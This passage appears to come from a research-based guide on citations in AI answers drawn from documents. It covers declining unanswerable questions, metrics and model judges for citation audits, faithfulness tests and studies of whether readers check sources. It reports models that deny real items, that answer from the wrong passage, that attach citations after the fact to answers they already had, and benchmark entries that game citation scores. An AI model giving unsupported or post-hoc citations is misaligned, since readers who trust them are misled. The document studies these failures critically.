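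Retrieval makes it harder to recognize when the documents don't contain an answer, because a search nearly always returns something. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features that the video game Minecraft gained after the date of the documents they could search. The models reported that they lacked the answer 17% of the time without any search and 56% after one search. When they could request further searches, the figure fell to 46%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than a percentage point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B reported after one search that it couldn't answer a question about the "Sulfur Cube", but after more searches it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. A contract system that can't find the definition of "Material Acquisition" could similarly answer using the definition of "Permitted Acquisition".

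Some of the other responses denied that the feature existed. Asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the game had no such item, so the protection was zero. The item was real but missing from the documents. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had no basis for the denial. Concluding that a contract has no prepayment fee after searching only part of it is the same error.

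Training a model to decline doesn't remove the trade-off. One small model trained this way declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Newer and larger models were no better at declining when they lacked an answer.

The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, lists ways to reduce the impact of errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to make their own decisions. These principles are general, so the builder has to specify what the system must report when a search fails or two clauses conflict.

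A system can answer part of a question and decline the rest. If a search finds clause 7.2 but misses clause 1.1, the system can still answer, "The cap is 3.50 (clause 7.2(a)), or 4.00 for four quarters after a Material Acquisition (clause 7.2(b)). I did not find the definition of that term, so I can't say which cap applies to this purchase." The cited clauses support both figures, and the director knows which definition to look for.

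## Measuring whether citations support their claims

An audit of citations takes a sample of answers and checks whether the cited passages support the claims. One person can do a small audit with a spreadsheet:

1. Collect answers to questions that readers actually ask.
2. Split each answer into claims, and reword each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Open every citation and copy the text that a reader would see there.
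4. Judge whether each passage supports any part of its claim. Then judge whether all the passages cited for the claim, taken together, support the whole of it, part of it or none of it.
5. Turn these judgements into scores.
6. If a model made the judgements, have people repeat a random sample of them.

The answers should come from the product that readers use, because a company's developer interface can behave differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that 7.3% of answers from consumer products had no citations, compared with 19.8% from the corresponding developer interfaces. One model, gpt-5.4-mini, searched the web for only half of its requests.

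Splitting an answer into separate claims can also hide the most important one. The wrong answer "Yes. The cap rises to 4.00 after a Material Acquisition (clause 7.2(b))" passes if the auditor drops "Yes" because it is too short to check. If the auditor expands "Yes" to "Debt may reach 3.8 times earnings after this $40 million purchase", the audit catches the error. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check every statement about the outside world, even ones as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". The only exemptions were a system's statements about itself and its questions to the user.

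Their annotators took about four minutes per answer with citations, so 300 answers would take about 20 hours. Contracts would probably take longer.

### Precision, recall and F1

Citation precision is the share of the passages cited for a claim that are relevant to it. Citation recall measures how fully the cited passages together support the claim, with a score of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

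Suppose the system gives the finance director this answer: "No. The ordinary cap is 3.50 (clause 7.2(a)). It rises to 4.00 for four quarters after a Material Acquisition (clauses 7.2(b) and 12.1). It does not rise here, because a $40 million purchase is not a Material Acquisition (clause 7.2(b))." Clause 12.1 covers the sending of notices, not the cap. The scores below exclude the opening "No".

| Claim | Cited clauses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
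|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The ordinary cap | 7.2(a) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B. The higher cap | 7.2(b), 12.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C. Why it does not apply | 7.2(b) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Mean | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Claim C gets only partial credit because the cited clause, 7.2(b), shows that the cap rises only after a Material Acquisition but doesn't give the threshold, which is in clause 1.1. If the claim had been only that the purchase is not a Material Acquisition, clause 7.2(b) would not have supported it, and all three scores would be 0.

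Claims B and C have the same F1, but the mistake in C is worse. The director spends an extra minute reading the notices clause because of the unneeded citation in B, whereas C lacks a citation for the number needed to answer the question. An audit should therefore report precision and recall separately, along with the share of claims with full support, which is two out of three here.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. If a system cited all 200 pages of an agreement separately for a claim that depends on one page, recall would be 1 and precision 0.005. Their ordinary average would be 0.50, but F1 would be 0.01. Precision also depends on the size of the cited units. None of these scores measures whether the answer is right, so CiteVQA's joint score also grades the answer.

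### The scoring rules in ALCE and LongBench-Cite

ALCE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, treats each sentence of an answer as one claim. It uses a model called TRUE, trained to detect whether one text implies another. A sentence has a recall of 1 if its cited passages, joined together, imply it, and 0 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't imply the sentence alone but the other cited passages together do. A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

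Zhang and colleagues created LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for long documents that produced the citation scores in the section on producing citations. GPT-4o judges the citations, giving half credit for partial support and counting a citation as relevant if its passage supports any part of the claim. The benchmark also records the average length of the citations, to expose systems that raise their scores by citing huge passages.

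The two sets of rules give different scores for the same loan answer. Both average precision over all four citations in the answer.

| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The difference comes entirely from claim C, which scores zero under ALCE's rules. A vendor's score of 0.79 therefore isn't better than a competitor's 0.57 unless both companies used the same rules.

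The benchmarks also differ in how they score sentences without citations. ALCE gives them a recall of 0. LongBench-Cite uses GPT-4o to classify them, and gives a recall of 1 to any that is an introduction, a transition, or a summary or inference based on the rest of the answer. This is reasonable for "The agreement sets two caps:", but it could also give a recall of 1 to the mistaken "Yes" above, so an auditor of contract answers should score conclusions as claims.

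Gao and colleagues also tested two ways of gaming the citation scores. One system returned the full top search result as its answer and cited it, which earned nearly perfect citation scores. Another version returned only the first two sentences of that result. ALCE's separate scores for fluency and correctness made both tricks detectable, since the full result was unnaturally long and the two-sentence version left out much of the correct answer.

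### How well model judges agree with people

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its decisions with people's. Raw agreement can be misleading, because a judge that approves every claim will agree with people 90% of the time if they find that 90% of the claims are supported. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

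| Judge | Material | Kappa for recall | Kappa for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, in Gao and colleagues | 100-word passages | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| TRUE, in Zhang and colleagues | Long documents | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, in Zhang and colleagues | Long documents | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, in Wang and colleagues | Long documents | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| The method in *ALiiCE* | Answers with citations inside sentences | 0.71 | 0.62 |

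TRUE did well on the short passages for which Gao and colleagues chose it, but badly on long documents. Its precision score on long documents was low partly because the human raters gave credit for partial support and ALCE's scoring doesn't. Even so, a model that judges citations well on encyclopedia passages may not do so on contracts, and the only way to find out is to compare its judgments with people's on contracts.

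GPT-4o was also stricter than people. For one model, Zhang and colleagues found an average F1 of 82.6 out of 100 when human annotators judged the citations and 67.4 when GPT-4o did. They attributed the gap to cited text with words that are unclear out of context, such as "he" or "our method". Giving the judge the surrounding text can reduce the problem.

A model judge can agree more with another model than with people. Wang and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-4o on F1, but 0.72 with human annotators. The samples were different, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that models share some mistakes and that checking a judge against a second model is a poor substitute for checking it against people.

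Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, made the broadest comparison, with 25 automatic evaluators. Their benchmark, CAQA, has 161,174 examples built from a database of facts. They edited the facts behind each answer so that the cited text would fully support it, partly support it, contradict it or be irrelevant. They scored each evaluator on how well it recognized each category. These scores are also called F1, but they compare the evaluator's labels with the correct ones.

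Evaluators without special training often mistook partial support for full support. GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt had the highest score among them on partial support, at 0.52, compared with its 0.79 on full support. Its overall score fell from 0.75 when one citation was enough to 0.49 when it had to follow a chain of facts through several. Claim C requires such a chain, from the higher cap in clause 7.2(b) to the definition in clause 1.1.

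Shared words often misled the evaluators. In one example, the answer names the soundtrack of a video game, but the cited text mentions only a person who designed the game. Evaluators often accepted the citation because both texts contained "video game" and the game's name. A judge could just as easily accept clause 7.2(b) as support for claim C because both contain "Material Acquisition".

Training on CAQA's own examples raised most evaluators' scores above 0.90. But one evaluator that scored 0.93 on CAQA scored only 0.38 on 215 human-labelled examples from ALCE's data, and 0.24 on partial support. Other improvements have been small. *Document Attribution* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method that asks a model whether one text implies another beat the best earlier results by 0.27% on familiar data and 2.4% on unfamiliar data.

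All of these judges are older than the current frontier models, which probably do better. But even a good judge can give a misleading estimate when the failure rate is low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims lack support, and the judge catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the supported claims. It flags 40 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones, so the measured failure rate is 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. People should check the 135 flagged claims and a random sample of the other 865, which include the 10 unsupported claims the judge missed.

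### Testing whether the model relied on the passage

Auditors can check whether a cited passage supports a claim, but to test whether the model used that passage, they have to change the document and ask the question again.

The auditor learns the most by changing the fact that decides the answer. For example, the auditor could lower the threshold in clause 1.1 from $50 million to $30 million in a copy of the loan agreement, which would change the right answer from "no" to "yes". A model that still answers "no" and cites clause 1.1 has ignored or misread the clause.

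Deleting the clause is easier than changing it, but the result is harder to interpret, because a model that still gives the same answer may be relying on its memory or on another copy of the fact. The auditor should therefore look for other copies before changing or deleting the clause. The same model can also give different answers to the same question, so it helps to ask it several times with the original document for comparison.

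Wallat and colleagues propose another condition for a faithful citation. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. They tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a few words that it had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them at the end of another passage, and asked the question again.

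The model cited the altered passage for 12% of the words that reappeared in the new answer if that passage came from a random document. The figure was 57% if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues take this as evidence of post-rationalization, meaning that the model added citations to fit answers it already had.

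Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without the pasted words. The comparison matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. The model cited all of these passages before the words were pasted in, and afterwards it cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. These high rates therefore don't show that the pasted words attracted citations. For such passages, the test is meaningful only if it checks which sentence the citation belongs to.

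When Khan and Bhuyan altered a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the model moved its citation to that passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on web text. In one case, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still there. Three models trained further to search and answer correctly did no better, probably because their training rewarded right answers without regard to citations.

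These results show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. They are weaker evidence that the answer came from the model's memory, because the model could have read the original passage, which remained in the input. Khan and Bhuyan add that the altered passage does contain the pasted words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to use the passages. Changing the threshold in clause 1.1 avoids this ambiguity, because a model that uses the clause has to change its answer.

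### What a sample can establish

Suppose an auditor checks 300 claims and finds that the citations support all of them. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked.

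If six of the 300 claims fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. The table shows how this range changes with sample size.

| Claims checked | If none fail, the rate is below | If 2% fail, the range is |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.2% to 3.1% |

A demonstration with 50 perfect citations is therefore compatible with one failure in every 20 claims.

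These figures assume that the claims are independent, but claims in the same answer often fail together. If a search misses clause 1.1, every claim that depends on the definition may lack support. In the worst case, checking 300 claims from 50 answers provides no more information than checking 50 independent claims, and the limit after a perfect result rises from 1% to 5.8%. The simplest remedy is to check one randomly chosen claim from each of 300 answers.

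An auditor who wants to use every claim can follow Khan and Bhuyan, who drew whole questions at random from their sample, allowing repeats, recalculated the result, and did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the range. This doesn't work when the sample has no failures, because every redrawn sample will also have none. The auditor should then use the table with the number of answers in place of the number of claims.

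The people who check the claims also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues had three people judge each of 250 answers, and pairs of them agreed at least 82% of the time on every kind of judgement. With that much disagreement, one person's labels can't distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%. For rates this low, two people should judge each claim separately and then resolve any disagreements.

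A sample also covers only the kinds of questions and documents it was drawn from. An audit of citations in answers about debt caps shows little about citations in answers that need a table of interest rates, and the auditor has to repeat the audit when the model changes.

### From the 2023 audit to current systems

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues carried out the best-known audit of citations. They asked each of four search assistants 1,450 questions, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

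| Assistant | Sentences with full support (%) | Citations that support their sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 |

Excluding YouChat raises the first average, the share of sentences with full support, to 65%. People rated YouChat's answers the most useful of the four and Bing Chat's the least, although Bing Chat's citations were the most accurate. Bing Chat often copied its sources closely, even when they didn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated text about biological evolution. Four assistants are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to judge citations by how helpful an answer seems.

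The closest recent counterpart is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one claim in nine lacked support in its sources. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) gives the sample as 98,020 claims and cautions that the result depends on how well the researchers could retrieve the cited pages and settle doubtful cases.

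The 51.5% from the 2023 audit and the new 89% are not directly comparable, because the 2023 audit counted sentences and the new one counts claims. A sentence with three claims fails the older test if any one of them lacks support. Hirsch and colleagues found an average of 2.6 claims per sentence in their texts. At that rate, and if failures were spread at random, 89% of claims would correspond to about 74% of sentences. That is still clearly better than any of the four assistants in 2023, although the questions and the product were different.

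Comparable figures for ChatGPT, Claude and other current assistants are harder to find. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports the share of retrieved pages that each assistant cites, which ranges from 1.8% for Grok to 34.1% for DeepSeek, with ChatGPT at 13.3% and Claude at 19.9%. A high rate may mean that an assistant searches precisely or that it cites freely, so these figures don't measure whether the cited pages support the claims.

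## Whether readers check citations and catch errors

A citation prevents a mistake only if a reader opens it, notices that the passage doesn't support the claim, and acts on that. If readers completed each step 80% of the time, they would catch only about half of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Most experiments cover only one or two of these steps.

### Whether readers open citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the lower checking rates, from an experiment with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant asked GPT-4 ten questions about anything and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. A search engine found the citations after the model wrote the answer. For some participants, the software replaced them with random web addresses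 from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and moving the mouse over it displayed the address.

Participants looked at a citation's web address for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 looked at least once. Among those shown five citations, 58% looked at least once, compared with 25% of those shown one. These figures overstate checking, because readers can't tell from a web address whether the page supports the claim.

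Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by about 0.13, going by the coefficients in the paper. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but 0.13 points is a small difference. Their analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

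The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain, since only readers who hovered over a citation could tell which kind they had. Readers checked about one answer in ten, so those who checked would have had to lower their ratings by two or three points to produce the gap. Their average rating for random citations was 7.55, which is far too high for that. It is safer to conclude that people trusted answers with citations slightly more, and that most of them never looked at a citation.

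People who checked also gave lower ratings. Doubt may have led them to check, as Ding and colleagues interpret it, or checking may have caused the doubt. Finding a random address didn't lower a reader's ratings of later answers.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found far more checking. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with a model's verdict of true or false and a statement of its certainty. The evidence was in two documents in the same window, each of which opened with a click. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

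The task encouraged this. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. In an earlier pilot without the time limit, people only had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the model. Explanations had the opposite effect. Of the participants who saw only the verdict and the certainty, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% or 57% of those who also saw a written explanation, depending on the type. A builder who puts a summary of the evidence above the citations should expect fewer people to open them.

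Warren and colleagues contrast their result with two experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which the sources were links to outside web pages. In the 2025 experiment, participants clicked at least one link 22% to 28% of the time. In the 2024 experiment, they did so about 7% of the time, although the questions were about health.

Click rates are not always this low for health questions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people with university degrees eight difficult medical questions. A model's answer, with links, appeared beside a search panel. One group clicked a link for an estimated 56% of the questions. Another group, shown a diagram of the model's uncertainty at each step of its reasoning, did so for an estimated 32% and searched the web less. These readers seem to have used the uncertainty scores in place of checking, although designers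 add such scores to make readers more careful.

The studies counted different things, so the rates below give only a rough comparison.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering to see a web address | 10% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Clicking a link to an outside page | 22–28% of the time |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Clicking a link in the answer | 56% of questions, without uncertainty scores |
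| Warren and colleagues | Opening both documents in the same window | 64% of people did so for every claim |

Most of these participants were members of the public, but specialists are selective too. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 researchers who review papers for leading computing conferences, and surveyed 203 more. The interviewees considered checking citations a low priority and verified only selected ones. Their instructions gave them little reason to do more, since only one of the six conferences whose reviewer guidelines Fang and colleagues examined told reviewers to look up a paper's citations.

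This study covered self-reported habits with papers written by people, so it is weak evidence of how often specialists check a model's answers. But it gives an example of what happens when experts skip the check. A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Later papers have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. An analysis in 2017 found that fewer than a fifth of the citing papers mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

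### Whether checking reveals the error

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what readers notice once they have the evidence in front of them. Their 162 participants reviewed answers that a model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering the location of the study, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect with one of three aids:

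- the full article as a searchable PDF
- three paragraphs, which a keyword search had matched to the answer
- an explanation of the answer, written by a model

The researchers excluded and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open the material. The results therefore describe people who did look, unlike most readers in Ding's experiment.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
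|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Wrong answers detected (%), derived | 74 | 81 | 41 |
| Right answers accepted (%), derived | 91 | 84 | 98 |

The last two rows are derived from the rows above them. A right answer that a reader accepts counts towards both accuracy and acceptance, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. What remains depends only on the wrong answers:

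share of wrong answers detected = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.30) / 0.60

For the full article, this is (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.30) / 0.60, or about 74%. The figures are approximate because 30% was an average.

The paper's own analysis of the wrong answers fits the derived order. Detection was significantly worse with the explanation than with the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) or the paragraphs (by 1.78). The paper doesn't report a significant difference between the paragraphs and the full article, so that 7-point gap may be chance.

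Overall accuracy doesn't show how often readers with the explanation accepted wrong answers. It ranged only from 80.8% to 85.7%, with no significant differences, and a reader who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. Of the 30 wrong answers in every 100, readers with the explanation missed about 18, while readers with the full article missed 8 and readers with the paragraphs missed 6. The explanation group's overall accuracy was still similar because it rejected only one right answer, compared with 6 for the full-article group and 11 for the paragraph group.

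Rejecting correct answers would matter more in a more accurate product, just as false alarms do with a model judge. If only 5 answers in 100 were wrong, readers with the three paragraphs would catch 4 of them but also reject about 15 correct ones. However, people who rarely see errors would probably become less suspicious.

Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model that really tried to check the answers might have helped them more. Still, a product that asks a model to explain its own answer comes close to this setup.

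Readers did not notice that the explanations were hurting them. Average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups. Readers given explanations also rated their trust in the system that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those given the full article and 4.3 among those given the paragraphs, although all three groups reviewed answers of the same quality.

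Readers were about equally accurate with all three aids on short facts, such as the location of a study. For lists and summaries, readers with the full article were significantly more accurate than readers with the explanation. They also scored higher than readers with the paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paragraph group accepted fewer of these longer answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs were not enough to confirm it. Rejecting an answer is sensible when context is missing, but it wastes time if the answer was right.

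Most of the errors were probably easier to spot than the errors that matter in a contract. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, so any paragraph that mentioned Scotland would expose it. The wrong "Yes" about the loan is harder to catch because its citation to clause 7.2(b) is correct, and reading the clause could make the finance director more sure of the answer.

The other experiments also give reasons to doubt that opening a source is enough. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants who saw no uncertainty scores agreed with an estimated 52% of the wrong answers and 83% of the right ones, even though they clicked links for more than half of the questions. The groups that saw uncertainty scores were no more accurate overall. The questions were difficult, and some links were broken or irrelevant. One participant who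 reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the group that opened the most evidence was no better than the others at rejecting bad advice. When the model's verdict was wrong, participants used it in 36% of cases without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of the model's uncertainty. None of these differences was significant. The explanations quoted or summarized parts of the documents, so some people may not have needed to open both documents.

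This seems to conflict with the poor results for explanations in Irons and colleagues' study. The difference may be that their participants had only the explanation, whereas Warren's could compare it with the documents. Some of Warren's participants said they spotted errors in the model's logic by reading its explanation, or trusted the model less when its verdict contradicted the evidence. If access to the documents does explain the difference, a written explanation does less harm when it accompanies the passage than when it replaces it. Nobody has tested this in a single experiment, and the two tasks differed in other ways.

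Readers also judge sources by superficial signs. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess each document's reliability from its format and wording. Several treated statistics as a sign of quality. Readers could likewise trust a financial answer more because it cites a passage full of figures, whether or not the figures support it.

### Whether readers act on what they find

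The *PaperTrail* study is the closest test of claim-level citation with real specialists. Its tool breaks answers and papers into claims, then links each claim in an answer to matching claims and evidence in the papers. It also flags claims in the answer that have no support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers question a model about papers and then edit text the model had written. Each researcher worked once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source citations.

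The researchers trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but their confidence in the finished text and the amount of the model's text they kept did not change significantly. They appreciated the detail but found that it cluttered the screen, and they were short of time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the model to avoid a demanding task.

That conclusion depends on measuring reliance by edit distance, the number of characters a person added, removed or replaced, relative to the length of the text. Changing "may exceed" to "may not exceed" adds four characters and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a paragraph for style changes hundreds of characters and may correct nothing. If the model's text was mostly right, keeping it was also reasonable. With 26 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change. Counting how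 many planted errors each person corrected would have been a better test.

Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment had more encouraging results. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) suggest that sources help because they make an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete.

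Yet participants clicked the sources at most 28% of the time, so most of them can't have compared the answer with the page. Warren and colleagues think the names of the sources may explain much of the benefit. Kim and colleagues had selected sources with accurate information, and readers may have drawn conclusions just from which organizations were listed. The benefit may therefore not carry over to a system that cites poor sources, or good sources that don't support the claim. It is also unclear what would replace this effect for questions about a contract, where every citation leads to the same document.

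*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested citations for claims about data. The system analyses records of visits to an online shop. When it reports that 31.3% of certain visitors abandoned their carts, the reader can hover over the number to see which visits the system counted and how it calculated the share. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated ten such statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw the statements with citations, a third with the program code behind them, and a third with neither.

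| Statements | Citations | Program code | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all correct | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Second experiment, six correct | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Second experiment, four incorrect | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

Participants did very well on the incorrect statements because the system had marked the errors in red, both in the statement and in the explanation beside it. To rate these statements as inaccurate, they only had to believe the marking. The experiment therefore shows that people accept a clear warning attached to a particular number, which is useful if the warnings are reliable. It doesn't show that they would have found the errors themselves.

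The code group had no such marking, and on average its members couldn't decide whether the incorrect statements were accurate. One error was the claim that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844 times. Another was a percentage for visitors aged 45 to 70 that covered all ages, because the analysis had left out the age filter. Both errors were visible in the code or its output. Law and colleagues also note that they measured ratings rather than decisions, and a person who distrusts a number may not know how to correct it.

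Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about possible mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they reviewed. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited. A system that answers questions about contracts might, for example, replace "Answers may contain errors" with something like "This system sometimes overlooks definitions in clause 1.1."

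However, more detailed warnings aren't always better. When Villavicencio and colleagues highlighted the individual words a model was uncertain about, participants agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% without any highlighting.

### Why the results differ

Much of the variation in opening rates probably comes from whether checking was the task. Ding's participants asked questions out of curiosity, and nothing depended on the answers. Those in the fact-checking experiment had to judge a verdict, and checking was the only task Irons's participants had. Worledge and colleagues' finding that freer wording can triple checking time also comes from people whose job was to check. A finance director who asks about the debt cap wants to know whether a deal can go ahead, and checking the answer is an extra chore. Figures from experiments that require checking are therefore closer to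 an upper limit for ordinary use.

The effort of checking also matters. In Warren's study, the evidence was one click away in the same window, while Kim's participants had to go to another website and find the relevant part themselves. But the studies differed in so many other ways that the effect of placement alone is unknown. Warren and colleagues mention that their task may have seemed more important, and that their explanations pointed people to the documents.

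Expertise could help or hinder checking. A specialist is more likely to notice that a clause depends on a definition elsewhere, but may also feel able to judge an answer without opening the cited sources. The 26 researchers in the PaperTrail study became more suspicious without changing their edits, and the peer reviewers skipped many citations. Irons and colleagues expect professional data curators to be less inclined than the public to accept a model's explanations, but they didn't test any curators.

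The share of wrong answers was also far higher than would be acceptable in most products, and people who see errors that often soon learn to expect them. The share was 30% in Irons's study, 40% in Law's second experiment, and 50% in the fact-checking and medical studies.

Finally, the studies use "reliance" for different kinds of behaviour, such as agreeing with an answer, choosing to use a verdict or leaving text unedited. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, nearly all measured some form of reliance, but only six examined whether people verified the answer and two whether they doubted it. If a study measures only reliance and people accept a wrong answer, the result doesn't show whether they never checked, checked but missed the error, or noticed it and accepted the answer anyway. A more visible citation helps people who never checked, and a better passage helps those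 who missed the error, but those who noticed it may need more time or a rule that somebody has to sign off the answer.

### Section-level and claim-level citations

Very little of this research directly compares section-level with claim-level citations. PaperTrail comes closest, but it gave participants smaller claims and more specific evidence along with flags for missing support and omitted material, so the drop in trust could have come from the flags alone.

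Irons compared checking answers against a full article with checking them against three paragraphs, varying only how much of the source people saw. People checked answers 28% faster with the three paragraphs, with no significant loss of accuracy. News articles are short, so excerpts should save more time on a 200-page agreement, but they are also more likely to leave out a definition. Participants judged one extracted answer at a time, so the experiment didn't test single citations that cover several claims.

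Law's experiments happen to include a rough version of that comparison. Each citation belonged to one statement, while four pieces of code covered all ten statements, much as a section-level citation covers several claims. The two groups rated correct statements similarly. Their ratings of incorrect statements can't be compared fairly because only the citation group saw the red marking.

The main argument for claim-level citation is therefore that it reduces how much people have to read. It is still unclear whether it helps them catch more errors, and builders may have to test this with their own readers. The simplest test is to plant wrong answers among right ones, give each half of the readers a different kind of citation, and record whether they open the citations, whether they flag the errors, and what they do next.

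For such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 41% and 74%, each group would have to judge about 30 wrong answers. For the difference between 74% and 81%, each group would have to judge about 550, more than twice as many as in Irons's experiment. Both numbers assume independent judgements, so a test in which each person judges many answers would need more wrong answers judged. The planted errors should include some whose citations check out, like the "Yes" that cites clause 7.2(b).

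## Deciding how much verification an answer needs

Readers rarely check every claim in an answer, so they need a way to choose which ones to check. The choice depends on how likely a claim is to be wrong, how much harm the mistake would do and how long the check takes.

### The argument for checkable answers

The argument for citing a passage for every claim in high-stakes work has four premises. The person who signs the result remains responsible for it. A mistake can have serious consequences and be hard to spot in fluent text. Others may later need to reconstruct the basis for the answer. Finally, the source is usually at hand, so checking a claim takes little time.

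Responsibility makes people check an answer only if the consequences of skipping the check would be worse for them than the effort of doing it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check model-drafted briefs because courts sanction invented citations. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that certifying a court filing indicates that someone reviewed it, but how well the review works depends on failure rates that nobody has measured. A responsible person may also knowingly accept a small risk, as finance directors do when they rely on a colleague's memo.

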